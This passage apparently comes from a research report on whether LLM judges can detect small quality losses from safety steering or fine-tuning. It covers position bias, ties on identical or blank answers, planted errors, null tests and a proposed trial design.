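Identical answers are also an easy test, and two versions of a model rarely produce them. In a smaller experiment, Usami and colleagues made 60 pairs of answers that had different wording but met the same number of requirements. Three judges had always declared ties between identical answers, but all three picked winners among these pairs. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner every time, and in 58 pairs it chose the answer in the same position in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B picked a winner in 99% of comparisons,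 and in 27 pairs it preferred the same text in both orders. Qwen2.5-32B picked a winner in 26% of comparisons but never preferred the same text in both orders.

Judging each pair in both orders would largely cancel out Llama's position bias, but not Qwen2.5-14B's consistent preferences. Those preferences may not all be mistakes, because one answer can be clearer than another that meets the same requirements. But if a model's new version tended to use the wording a judge prefers, its win rate would be too high.

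As a judge, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but it chose a winner in all 80 pairs where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. An output filter could produce such answers if it blocks text without replacing it. In that case, the developer should count the blank answers with a program and exclude them from the judge's comparison.

For ratings of single answers, the developer can have the unchanged model answer every prompt twice and treat the two sets as "before" and "after". Over many such trials, a test at the 5% level should report a difference about 5% of the time. More false alarms than that would suggest a problem with the analysis, such as treating related questions as independent. This check can't reveal a bias towards the changed model's style, because both sets come from the unchanged model.

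### Answers with planted errors

Usami and colleagues also introduced losses of known size. They wrote answers to ten tasks with five requirements each. In each comparison, the better answer met every requirement the worse one did, plus one to five more. When the difference was one requirement, Llama-3.1-8B chose the better answer 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 94% and Qwen2.5-14B 100%. When it was five, all three always chose the better answer.

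Stricter instructions lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-32B picked a winner between equally complete answers from 26% to 0%. They also lowered its success rate on pairs that differed by one requirement from 94% to 50%, because it called many of them ties. Making a judge more cautious can therefore hide the small losses that the developer wants to find. These percentages are rough because there were only ten tasks and few results under the strict instructions.

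An LLM judge can spot a missing requirement more easily than a wrong fact because it can compare the answer with the request. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, a factual error in every answer lowered the score by only 13%.

Planted errors also tend to be neater than real ones. A researcher who changes a date leaves the rest of the answer intact, and the contradiction may reveal the error. A model that gets the date wrong may build a consistent argument around it, which makes the error harder to notice. But a model that has lost some ability may also give less confident answers or make several mistakes at once. The judge's penalty for planted errors could therefore be higher or lower than its penalty for the errors an intervention causes.

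### From large losses to small ones

Strong steering can make a model repetitive, irrelevant and inaccurate at once, so a judge has several signs of damage to detect. Safety training may make a few answers incorrect while leaving the prose intact. The fall in both kinds of score under honesty steering is therefore weak evidence that a judge would detect a one-point loss of accuracy after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues didn't have a judge rate helpfulness in *Safety Tax*, so the large reasoning losses they found don't show whether a judge would detect such a loss either.

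A better trial would use the same answers for both measurements. The model would write full solutions to thousands of maths and science questions before and after the intervention. A program would compare each final result with the answer key, and a judge without the key would rate the whole solution. The developer could then see how much the rating falls when a solution goes from right to wrong, and whether it also changes when both solutions are right. This would test the judge on errors the intervention caused instead of invented ones.

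The trial would need several strengths of the same intervention, including some that lower accuracy by only a point or two. For fine-tuning, the developer could vary the number of safety examples. The trial would also need a control model given the same amount of further training on harmless material, since any additional training can change a model's style and accuracy. Neither Herbster and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared safety training with such a control.

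Even this wouldn't show whether judges can detect a small decline in the quality of letters or medical explanations, which have no answer key. For those, the developer would need careful human ratings of both versions at each strength. An easier first step would be to extend SteerScope, whose code is public and already runs MMLU at many strengths. Researchers could steer a model towards refusal instead of an arbitrary concept, and have a judge rate the answers for helpfulness on a ten-point scale.
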